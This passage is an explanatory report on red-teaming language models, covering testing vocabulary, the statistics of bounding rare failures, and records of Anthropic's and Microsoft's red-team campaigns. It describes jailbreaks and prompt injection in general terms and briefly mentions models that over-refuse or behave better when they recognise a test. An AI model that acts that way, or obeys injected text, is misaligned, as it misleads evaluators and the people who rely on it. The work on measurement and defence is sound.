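# Why human red-teaming of language models is not enough, and how test suites can feed back into training

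## Red-teaming, test suites and what each is for

Red-teaming a language model means trying to make it misbehave, so that its developer finds the failure before somebody else does. The attackers may be employees, hired workers, outside experts or other programs. A test suite is a stored collection of tests, each with a rule for passing, that a developer can run again on any model, including later versions of the same one. Developers rely on both, which are good at different things. Much of the argument over whether human red-teaming is enough depends on what people want from it.

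### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model's behaviour comes from training, not from a written list of rules. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers begin with pre-training, in which they feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the network's internal connections when it makes mistakes. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world but has no consistent way of responding to users. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, they let the model produce its own answers, reward the good ones and penalise the bad. The reward can come from people who say which answers they prefer, or from an automatic check where answers are either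 right or wrong, as in mathematics and code.

Nobody can learn how a model will respond to a new request by reading its code; somebody has to make the request. Training meant to fix one fault can also disturb behaviour that was fine before. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them, and they keep adjusting models after release. A test they consult between rounds therefore influences the next version, even if none of its questions enter the training data.

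People usually use a language model as part of a larger product. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing, and many products add a filter that blocks harmful requests or replies. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, a guide for companies that build on such models, recommends testing both the underlying model and the finished application, with and without the protective measures. A failure in the underlying model may never reach a customer, and a filter that works in one product may have gaps in another.

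### The vocabulary

The example in this section is a homework tutor, a language model that a school has trained to give pupils hints but not full answers. Nothing terrible happens when it fails, but the field's terms for more serious cases all apply to it.

| Term | Meaning | With the homework tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, to find the failure before others find it | A teacher spends an afternoon trying to get full answers out of the tutor before the pupils start using it |
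| Test case | One input, or one simulated situation, together with a rule for deciding whether the response passes | A pupil asks for the answer to question 4; the reply passes if it gives a hint and leaves out the answer, 36 |
| Test suite | A stored collection of test cases that anyone can run again on any model | Two hundred such requests about fractions, kept in a file |
| Grader | The person, program or model that decides whether a response passes | A short program that searches each reply for the answer |
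| Attack success rate | The share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which an attacker gets the forbidden behaviour | The teacher tries 50 times and gets a full answer 6 times: 12% of attempts |
| Jailbreak | A user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse | A pupil's message gets the tutor to write out the full answer |
| Prompt injection | Text, often hidden in a web page, file or e-mail, that makes a model follow someone other than its rightful user or developer | A worksheet that the pupil uploads contains a line from its publisher, and the tutor starts recommending the publisher's books |
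| Regression test | A test that developers rerun after every change, to find behaviour that used to be right and no longer is | After each update the school reruns the questions that the tutor used to handle properly |

People use the term "red-teaming" more loosely than the table suggests. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it as a structured testing effort that often, but not always, uses adversarial methods. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) defines it as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them. In the interviews with researchers for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), participants' ideas of the practice differed fundamentally, and one used the word for setting one language model to attack another. A company that says it "red-teamed" a model may therefore mean that a few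 people typed prompts for an afternoon or that a program generated half a million questions.

Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections differ in who carries out the attack. NIST classes jailbreaks as direct attacks, which come from the system's user. An indirect prompt injection comes from someone who controls a source the model reads, such as the publisher of the worksheet, and not from the pupil who uploaded it. NIST also recognises direct prompt injections, which the user types in, so two counts of "prompt injections" may cover different attacks.

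A grader is easy to define but hard to get right. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, compares three kinds: code, language models and human experts. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but brittle. For example, a program that searches for "36" will fail a reply that gives the answer as "thirty-six". A language model can apply a written rubric to free text, but its verdicts vary from run to run, and people have to calibrate it against their own judgement. Human experts set the standard for the other two, but they are slow and expensive. The rule for passing can also be wrong. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the customer a better result than the test expected.

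A model's output varies, so it can pass a test case on one run and fail it on the next. A tutor that passes a case on 75% of runs will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³), so a single pass is weak evidence that it will treat pupils correctly every time.

The attack success rate needs the most care because it is easily mistaken for a property of the model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks that a judge (the grader) marks as successful. Suppose the teacher's 50 attempts covered ten homework questions, five attempts each, and all six successes fell on three of the questions. The rate is then 12% of attempts and 30% of questions, and both figures are correct. With twenty attempts per question, the second figure would probably rise even if the tutor stayed the same. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations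 Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the general point that a result depends on the model, the procedure for drawing out the behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumptions about who attacks and how) and the sampling. Changing any of the last four can change the number even if the model stays the same.

### Finding failures and estimating rates

People test language models to discover kinds of failure that nobody has noticed yet and to estimate how often known kinds occur. The estimates let a developer compare two models, or one model before and after a fix. Most disputes about red-teaming come from using one method for both purposes.

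A biased search helps red-teamers find failures. A good red-teamer follows hunches, drops lines of attack that lead nowhere and presses those that show promise, and a single clear example is enough to prove that a failure exists. Estimating how often failures occur requires almost the opposite approach. Someone must decide in advance which requests count, draw a fair sample of them, give the same ones to each model and grade every reply by the same rule. Suppose a teacher testing an AI tutor finds on the eleventh try that it gives away every answer in geometry. That is useful for the school to know, but the school still can't estimate how many answers pupils will extract in a normal week, because the teacher's eleven tries are not a sample of what pupils do.

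Chouldechova and colleagues treat an observed attack success rate as a statistical estimate, so there must be a quantity that it estimates. To define that quantity, a tester needs what they call a probabilistic threat model, written (*s*, *D*, *C*). Here *s* is the true criterion for which responses count as failures, *D* is a distribution over the harmful requests of interest, and *C* is the conditions, such as the attackers' resources and information. In an actual test, the grader stands in for *s*, often badly, and the list of requests stands in for *D*. They compare the problem to a drug trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the old one, but the researchers followed the first group for two years and the second for three. Those rates don't show that the new drug is better, because they measure survival over different periods. Chouldechova and colleagues find that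 similar mismatches are common in published comparisons of attack success rates. A human campaign in which the attackers choose their own targets also leaves *D* undefined, however many attacks it collects.

Some organisations deliberately separate red-teaming from measurement. Microsoft advises starting with open-ended manual red-teaming to list harms, and only then measuring them systematically. It warns against treating individual examples as a metric of how widespread a harm is. Its own red team passes each issue to a separate measurement team, which evaluates how much of a threat it might be. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Microsoft, describes a similar sequence in which red-team findings set the priorities for measurement at scale, then developers put mitigations in place and rerun the evaluations. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*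 (2026), evaluation guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, excludes red-team testing from its scope.

Others use red-teaming both to find harms and to measure them. Ganguli and colleagues set out to "simultaneously discover, measure, and attempt to reduce" harmful outputs. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a policy memo on the same study, recommends red-teaming both for identifying unanticipated impacts and for quantifying their magnitude and likelihood. This approach has some merit because human attackers adapt to the model in front of them, while a fixed list of prompts does not. In the Anthropic study, a safety instruction that had looked effective on fixed prompts made no discernible difference against people. The researchers also assigned attackers to models at random and did not tell them which model they had, which makes a comparison between the models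 reasonably fair. However, the absolute rate of harmful outputs in such a study does not predict what ordinary users will meet.

The opposite mistake is to rely on a test suite to find new failures. A suite covers only the failures that somebody thought to include, so a perfect score on two hundred questions about fractions is no evidence that a model can do geometry. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that fixed suites are useful for comparison but argues that a red-teaming system should also discover new failures. It therefore scores each failure on novelty, measured by distance from known attacks, as well as on whether it recurs in independent trials.

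Red-teaming contributes to a test suite when a tester records a failure they found as a test case. Anthropic suggests starting a suite with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures, including those users have reported. Once a system reliably passes a case, that case can move into a regression suite, where the pass rate should stay close to 100% and any drop is a sign that something has broken.

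### Where the practice came from

The term "red-teaming" dates from Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran for the US military in the early 1960s, in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. The term later spread to computer security, where, according to *AI Red-Teaming is a Sociotechnical System. Now What?* (2024), red teams infiltrated information systems to simulate worst cases such as the theft of sensitive data. Its meaning widened again with language models, because ordinary use, not only an attack, can produce harmful output. Microsoft therefore recommends recruiting ordinary users alongside people with security testing experience. Success is also harder to recognise with language models than in a break-in, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a chatbot's joke was offensive.

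*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) begins with the case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Microsoft took it down within 16 hours, after several users got it to send racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but said it had "made a critical oversight for this specific attack".

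Before 2022, the usual way to look for such oversights was to pay people to write test questions by hand, or to talk to a chatbot and try to provoke it. The Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, from 2021, holds about 5,000 such conversations. Perez and colleagues considered this approach effective, but thought its expense limited the number and variety of failures it found.

Two papers in 2022 took this kind of work in opposite directions. In February, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the human questioner with a language model. One model wrote the test cases, the target model replied, and a classifier trained on the 2021 conversations flagged offensive replies. Later that year, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic expanded the human testing instead, having 324 crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with several models, pick the more harmful of two replies at each turn, and rate their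 own success at the end. Ethan Perez worked on both papers, and neither group thought its method was sufficient. The DeepMind group warned that a biased question-writing model limits the variety of the tests and that a flawed classifier can miss failures entirely. The Anthropic group called fully manual work expensive and possibly slow, and left a direct comparison with automated attackers for future work.

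From the beginning, both groups also meant to train models on the results of their tests. Perez and colleagues proposed, among other fixes, deleting offensive passages from the training data and training the model to make its original harmful reply less likely. Anthropic used the workers' choices between replies to train a second model to score harmlessness, then used its scores as a reward in reinforcement learning.

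### What the evidence has to settle

Whether human red-teaming is enough depends on what it misses, which a campaign's own records cannot show. That evidence has to come from other attackers working on the same model, from calculations of how common a failure can be and still escape a given number of tries, or from faults found after release.

Test suites may not make up for what human red-teaming misses. A suite can be large and easy to rerun but still miss problems that the people or models that wrote it overlooked. Its grader can also pass bad answers or fail good ones, and repeat those errors on every rerun.

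The hardest question about training on test results is whether it makes models better or only better at the tests. Suppose the school trains its tutor on the two hundred fractions questions until the grader passes every reply. The tutor may have learnt to give hints, or it may have learnt to recognise those two hundred questions. It may also have learnt to refuse anything with a fraction in it, which passes a grader that only checks that the reply doesn't contain the answer, but doesn't help a pupil. Researchers call this over-refusal, and it is one reason Anthropic advises testing cases where a behaviour should occur as well as cases where it should not. To find out what the tutor learnt, the school needs a held-out test, made up of questions that were kept out of training and differ enough from the original two hundred that the tutor can't answer them from memory alone.

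## What a clean test result proves: the statistics of rare failures

A red-teaming campaign that finds no failures is good news, but how good depends on how many tries it included and how rare the failure is. If the tries are independent and drawn at random from the conversations a developer cares about, a short calculation gives the highest failure rate that could plausibly have gone undetected. Human red-teaming rarely meets either condition, so for a human campaign the calculation gives only a best case.

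### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations. One conversation passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent conversations all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* traces it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal.

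After 10,000 independent clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. A model failing at that rate would fail about 300 times in a million conversations. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test alone can't show that. Excluding a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even this rate matters for a popular product, because at a million queries a day it means one harmful output a day on average.

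The constant in the 3/*n* bound depends on whether the confidence interval is one-sided or two-sided. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which splits the 5% between the two ends and gives about 3.7/*n* instead.

Published test suites have far fewer than 10,000 prompts. A clean result on AdvBench, a widely used suite of 520 harmful requests, puts an upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, on the failure rate. A model that fails on one such request in a thousand has a 59% chance of passing all 520. Real failure rates can be lower than that. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites a violation rate of 0.0559% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking on the company's internal safety benchmarks, which is more than 500 failures per million such queries. At that rate,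 a model would pass all the prompts in a 1,000-prompt test more often than not.

Measuring a failure rate takes many more trials than bounding it. About 300,000 clean runs are enough to exclude a rate of 1 in 100,000, but Kim and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about 10 million runs to estimate a rate of that size with a standard error of one in a million. A tester comparing two models needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is only 23%.

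### What a clean result does to the odds

An upper bound doesn't tell a developer how much a clean result should change their mind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* approaches this by comparing two hypotheses: either the model fails at an unacceptable rate *p*ᵤ, or it fails at an acceptable rate *p*ₛ. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a clean run of *n* trials is under each:

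Λ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

After the test, the odds that the model is unacceptable are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. A Λ of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a Λ of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth. The paper sets the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one because a 50% reduction is the improvement safety reports most often claim.

If the unacceptable failure rate is 1%, 138 prompts without a failure halve the odds that the model fails at that rate rather than at the alternative rate, and 458 cut those odds tenfold. The paper also uses a standard that needs no second hypothesis, under which a model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure. All these prompt counts grow in proportion as failures become rarer.

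| What the clean result should achieve | Failure rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unacceptable | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leave a model with this failure rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

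How strong the evidence from a clean test must be depends on the stakes. If a regulator starts from even odds that a model is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the evidence must cut those odds a hundredfold to justify release.

The table also implies that, with a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the failure rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000. More varied prompts don't lower this limit, and comparing against a model that never fails lowers it only to about 0.7 in 100,000. For failures this rare, the paper advises developers to rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger test suites. It doesn't claim that any particular danger is below the limit, because nobody has good estimates of the rates.

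For more common failures, a clean result can be strong evidence. The paper calculates that at a 1% failure rate, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. Both results favour the safer hypothesis, because a model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts. One failure cuts the odds of the less safe hypothesis about sevenfold, and a clean run cuts them about fourteenfold.

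In a run of 520 prompts, a clean result and a single failure point in opposite directions only when the unacceptable rate is below about 0.27%. At 0.2%, for example, a clean run divides the odds that the model has the unacceptable rate by 1.7, and one failure multiplies them by 1.2, so the clean run is stronger evidence. Below about 0.13%, the failure is stronger evidence. For very rare failures, a clean run barely changes the odds, while a single failure nearly doubles them.

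Sometimes the worry is whether a model can produce a dangerous output at all, not how often it does. One reproducible example then nearly settles the question, while a clean result on any number of prompts is almost no evidence that the model can't.

### Why human attempts do not fit the formula

The calculations so far assume independent trials, but even fixed test suites don't meet that assumption. They often contain many variants of the same request, and a model that handles one variant properly will probably handle the others too. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group of related items and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

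A human attacker's attempts are much further from independent, because a good attacker uses each reply to choose the next attempt. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* counts a hundred messages sent this way by one expert as a single trial. A second trial would need a different person with no knowledge of what the first one tried. By this count, a developer who runs ten separate campaigns and finds nothing has ten clean trials. The exact form of the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 26% on the chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed, but this isn't a failure rate per conversation.

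Red-teamers' prompts also aren't a representative sample of what users will ask. A clean result on one distribution of requests doesn't limit the failure rate on another, unless there is reason to think the two are related. The paper compared AdvBench and another public suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the suites' prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This shows only that the suites don't represent ordinary use. They may be closer to real attacks, but the paper found no large public collection of those.

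Red-teamers try harder than ordinary users to make a model fail, so a clean campaign can reasonably be treated as a cautious test for the kinds of request they made. It doesn't test other kinds, including harmless requests that nobody thought to try because they seemed too dull to cause trouble.

### How well a campaign tells safe models from unsafe ones

The paper's better defence of skilled red-teaming is that a trial's value depends on how much its likely outcome differs between safe and unsafe models. Suppose a campaign succeeds with probability *q*₁ against an unacceptable model and *q*₀ against an acceptable one. A failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀).

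Suppose a red-teaming campaign breaks 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it doesn't break a model, the odds that the model is unacceptable fall ninefold. With a fixed test suite and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the same reduction takes about 4,400 clean prompts. But if a campaign breaks 90% of unacceptable models and 85% of acceptable ones, a clean result cuts the odds by only a third, and five in a row are weaker evidence than one from the first campaign. If it breaks 90% of both, a clean result is no evidence. To judge a clean result, we therefore need the campaign's success rate against acceptable models as well as unacceptable ones.

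These rates are illustrative. To estimate *q*₁, a developer has to run the campaign against a reference model known to have the fault, and the paper found that almost no laboratory reports such a figure. Estimating *q*₀ is harder still, because it requires a model known to be acceptable. If nine of ten campaigns against the faulty reference model succeeded, the true *q*₁ could still be anywhere from about 56% to 99.7%. At the lower end, with *q*₀ still at 10%, a clean campaign would only halve the odds that the model has the fault. The estimate of *q*₁ would also be too high if the model under test behaved better because it recognised the test. The defence is sound in principle, but few developers could currently use it to quantify the evidence from a clean campaign.

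### Asking the same question many times

A model's replies to the same prompt vary, so a tester can learn more from each prompt by sending it repeatedly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that a randomly sampled reply shows the behaviour being tested for. A single reply can only pass or fail, so one pass doesn't show whether the prompt never elicits the behaviour or elicits it once in a thousand tries.

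Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small, safety-trained open models. With one reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 replies per request, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, a difference that the single-reply test missed. For the best of the five, Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

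These percentages count requests that produced a harmful reply at least once, not the harmful replies themselves. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), the share of unsafe replies from Qwen 2.5 7B was 7.50% with five samples per prompt and 7.54% with 150, while the number of prompts that had produced an unsafe reply roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. The model was no less safe, but the extra samples revealed more of its weak points. The number of weak points matters more than the share of unsafe replies when an attacker can keep asking, while the reverse is true for users who ask once.

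Developers' reports sometimes mix these units. For Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. It sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were judged more harmful, so readers can calculate a failure rate per prompt but not per response.

The number of samples needed depends on the purpose. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that judging prompts by a single response misclassifies 7.6% of them, and recommends at least three samples of each. Three samples may show how a model usually responds to a prompt, but they are almost useless for detecting rare failures. If all three are clean, they only exclude failure rates above 63% for that prompt, at 95% confidence. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of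 the combinations of prompt and model showed no failure in three samples, but more samples could still reveal failures in them.

Repeated sampling also gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it will flag 63% of safe prompts at least once in 10,000 samples. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 50 requests 100 times each, and the share with at least one reported success was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the grader. The 100% came from a grader that counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, and some of the replies were incoherent. Angell and colleagues used a trained judge and acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. About 82% of their requests to Olmo-3-7B were never flagged in 10,000 samples, so the judge must have wrongly flagged far fewer than 1 in 10,000 safe replies from that model.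 For the other models, some of the increase may still be grader error.

Even with a single grader, the gap between two models depends on what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sampled 90 prompts 100 times each and converted the failure rates into expected failures per 100,000 uses. When only harmful replies counted, Google's Gemma 3N E4B had 5,361 failures and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had 1,262, or about 4 to 1. The ratio rose to 11 to 1 when replies that should have been refusals were added, then fell to 2.5 to 1 when gibberish was added too. The conversion assumes that real users send the same mix of prompts as the test. Broadwater also warns that repeated replies may not be fully independent, which would make the error margins too narrow.

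### Forecasting the worst query

Elicitation probabilities make it possible to forecast failures that have not yet happened. Most queries in a test may have tiny probabilities, but some are larger than others, and the largest ones give an idea of what a bigger sample would contain. Jones and colleagues use this to predict the highest elicitation probability among, say, 100,000 queries from a test of 1,000:

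1. Draw 1,000 queries from the same source as the queries expected after release, and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one note the fraction of queries that score at least as high: 1 in 1,000 for the top query, 2 in 1,000 for the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that fraction against the score.
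5. Extend the line to a fraction of 1 in 100,000, read off the score there and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, these maxima follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this scale. They support this assumption with data and with an analogy to how models improve with more training, but they don't prove it.

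The assumption means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. Yet a test of the 1,000 queries with one reply each would almost certainly have produced no failures.

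Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each query gets a single reply. This is one minus the product of (1 − *p*) over all queries, where *p* is each query's chance of failure. It can be high even if no query is especially dangerous. With 100,000 queries that each fail on average once in 100,000 replies, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used small sets of these queries to predict the worst query in larger sets. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the set sizes and models they tried, the figure was 72%. The average error across all settings was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten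 must have missed by a factor of more than a thousand on average. The forecasts were too low, and therefore falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest.

In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling, although a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked for a key piece of information anywhere in them. The forecasts remained accurate. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

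The method relies on ten data points, so an unusual test set can make its forecasts inaccurate, and a small set may not reach the part of the distribution where the straight line applies. The researchers checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, far short of the billions of queries that popular models receive. The biggest limitation is that test queries and later queries must come from the same distribution. Attackers who learn from the model's replies, or users who find new uses for it, break that condition, so a forecast based on past attacks can't cover methods invented later.

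### Measuring very low rates with fewer tests

When a failure happens once in 10,000 replies, measuring its rate by repeated sampling takes a very large number of replies. Several groups in 2026 found ways to measure such rates with fewer samples, mostly by making failures more common in the test and then correcting the estimate to account for this.

Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful replies more readily. They sample from the copy and weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the copy. If the copy is a thousand times as likely as the original to produce a reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method, called importance sampling, matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies, where plain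 sampling would most likely have found no failures. It requires access to the model's internal weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

Kim and colleagues change the inputs instead, using school maths problems in which a program fills in the names and numbers. They found that failures clustered on a few values. On one problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. Their method learns which values cause failures, tests those more often and corrects for the imbalance. At best it needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling, but most gains were below tenfold, and there was little or no gain where failures were spread out. These were arithmetic mistakes, but there is some evidence that harmful replies cluster too. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, a predictor based on the prompts' text picked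 out a tenth of the apparently clean prompts, and 41% of those later failed, compared with 16% of all the apparently clean ones.

Testers without access to a model's internals can estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this for replies that run on far too long. The researchers find the prompts with the longest replies, search near those for prompts with even longer ones, and multiply the probabilities of the stages, so three stages with a probability of one in ten each give one in a thousand. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, and the method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, a mathematical procedure generates the prompts, so the researchers present their results as reference values for comparing models, not as rates to expect in use. Forecasts made from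 replayed conversations begin with real traffic, but Eshra and colleagues note that these forecasts lose precision when the behaviour is very rare. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea within a single reply, by sampling more from partial replies that seem to be heading towards a failure.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that existing estimators can return zero for the rarest events even though the true probability is not zero. Nazeri and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating a lower bound. For a fixed prompt, they search possible replies for harmful ones and add up the probabilities the model assigns to them. The true probability of harm, as their grader defines it, can't be lower than that sum. A clean test gives a developer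 an upper bound, and this method can sometimes add a lower bound above zero.

Even a precise estimate for one prompt may not apply to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to trick the target. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the most harmful of the 25 versions. They then used estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But this was easier than predicting what a new attacker will ask, because they split the requests at random and almost every "unseen" request was a rewording of one they had already measured.

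## What large human red-teaming campaigns have recorded

Few developers publish a full record of a human red-teaming campaign, but Anthropic did in 2022. Ganguli and colleagues released 38,961 attacks and described how they recruited, paid and instructed the attackers, and how much reviewers agreed about the results. The models are long obsolete, but the records still show how a large group of people goes about red-teaming.

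### Anthropic's campaign of 2022

The 324 workers, all based in the United States, attacked four types of model, each in three sizes: 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in the network). The first type was a plain language model, and the second had examples of good conversations in its prompt. The third wrote 16 replies at each turn and showed the worker only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful, a method called rejection sampling. The researchers trained the fourth by reinforcement learning to earn good ratings from that scoring model. Nearly half of the attacks, 17,739, targeted the largest model of the second type, because the researchers needed them to train the scoring model.

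The researchers measured success in two ways. Each worker rated their own attack from 0 to 4, and by these ratings about 35% of attempts succeeded. The scoring model also rated every reply, and the researchers took the worst rating in each conversation. By both measures, models using rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, although their replies were often evasive. The scoring model's ratings also produced the study's best-known result, that models trained by reinforcement learning become harder to attack as they grow, but those models had been trained to maximise these ratings. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size.

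Reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 conversations, and the researchers compared their ratings and the original attacker's using Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure. Leaving out the attacker's rating raised it to at most 0.55.

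About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some reused one request with a word or two changed, which let them earn more when Anthropic paid most of them by the task. In the 1,000 reviewed conversations, the most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying. Self-harm, terrorism and child abuse were much rarer. Many conversations fell under "Other", so the researchers' list of 20 topics didn't cover everything the workers tried.

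Ganguli and colleagues also reported some of what the workers missed. The models' training data included computer code, yet the researchers saw no attacks that asked for harmful programs. Anthropic staff, testing informally, found a class of successful attacks that did not appear in the released data. When a worker got an answer about weapons or drugs, the researchers couldn't tell whether that worker knew enough to judge if it was dangerous.

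### Microsoft's hundred products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's professional AI red team, which was set up in 2018. From 2021 to October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. Fully manual testing became impractical as Microsoft released more products and each one had more to test, such as images, audio and the ability to act on a user's behalf. The team therefore built PyRIT, an open-source tool that generates variations of a prompt, runs attacks and scores the replies.

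People still decided what to look for. In one operation, the team connected a language model to speech software to see whether it could run a telephone scam, a risk that existing test suites did not cover. In another, testers talked to a chatbot while posing as users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one. Experts in psychology, sociology and medicine are helping Microsoft write guidelines on which replies are acceptable in such conversations. The team also found that an outdated component in a video product could have given an attacker access to internal systems. This serious fault was outside the model, so a test of the model alone would have missed it.

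Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models could judge simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team turned to specialists.

This is good evidence that people find failures nobody had listed. It is weaker evidence that tools could not have found them, because the team chose five cases from more than 80 operations and does not describe any product that people and tools tested separately. The team also does not report how often attacks succeeded.

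### How instructions change the result

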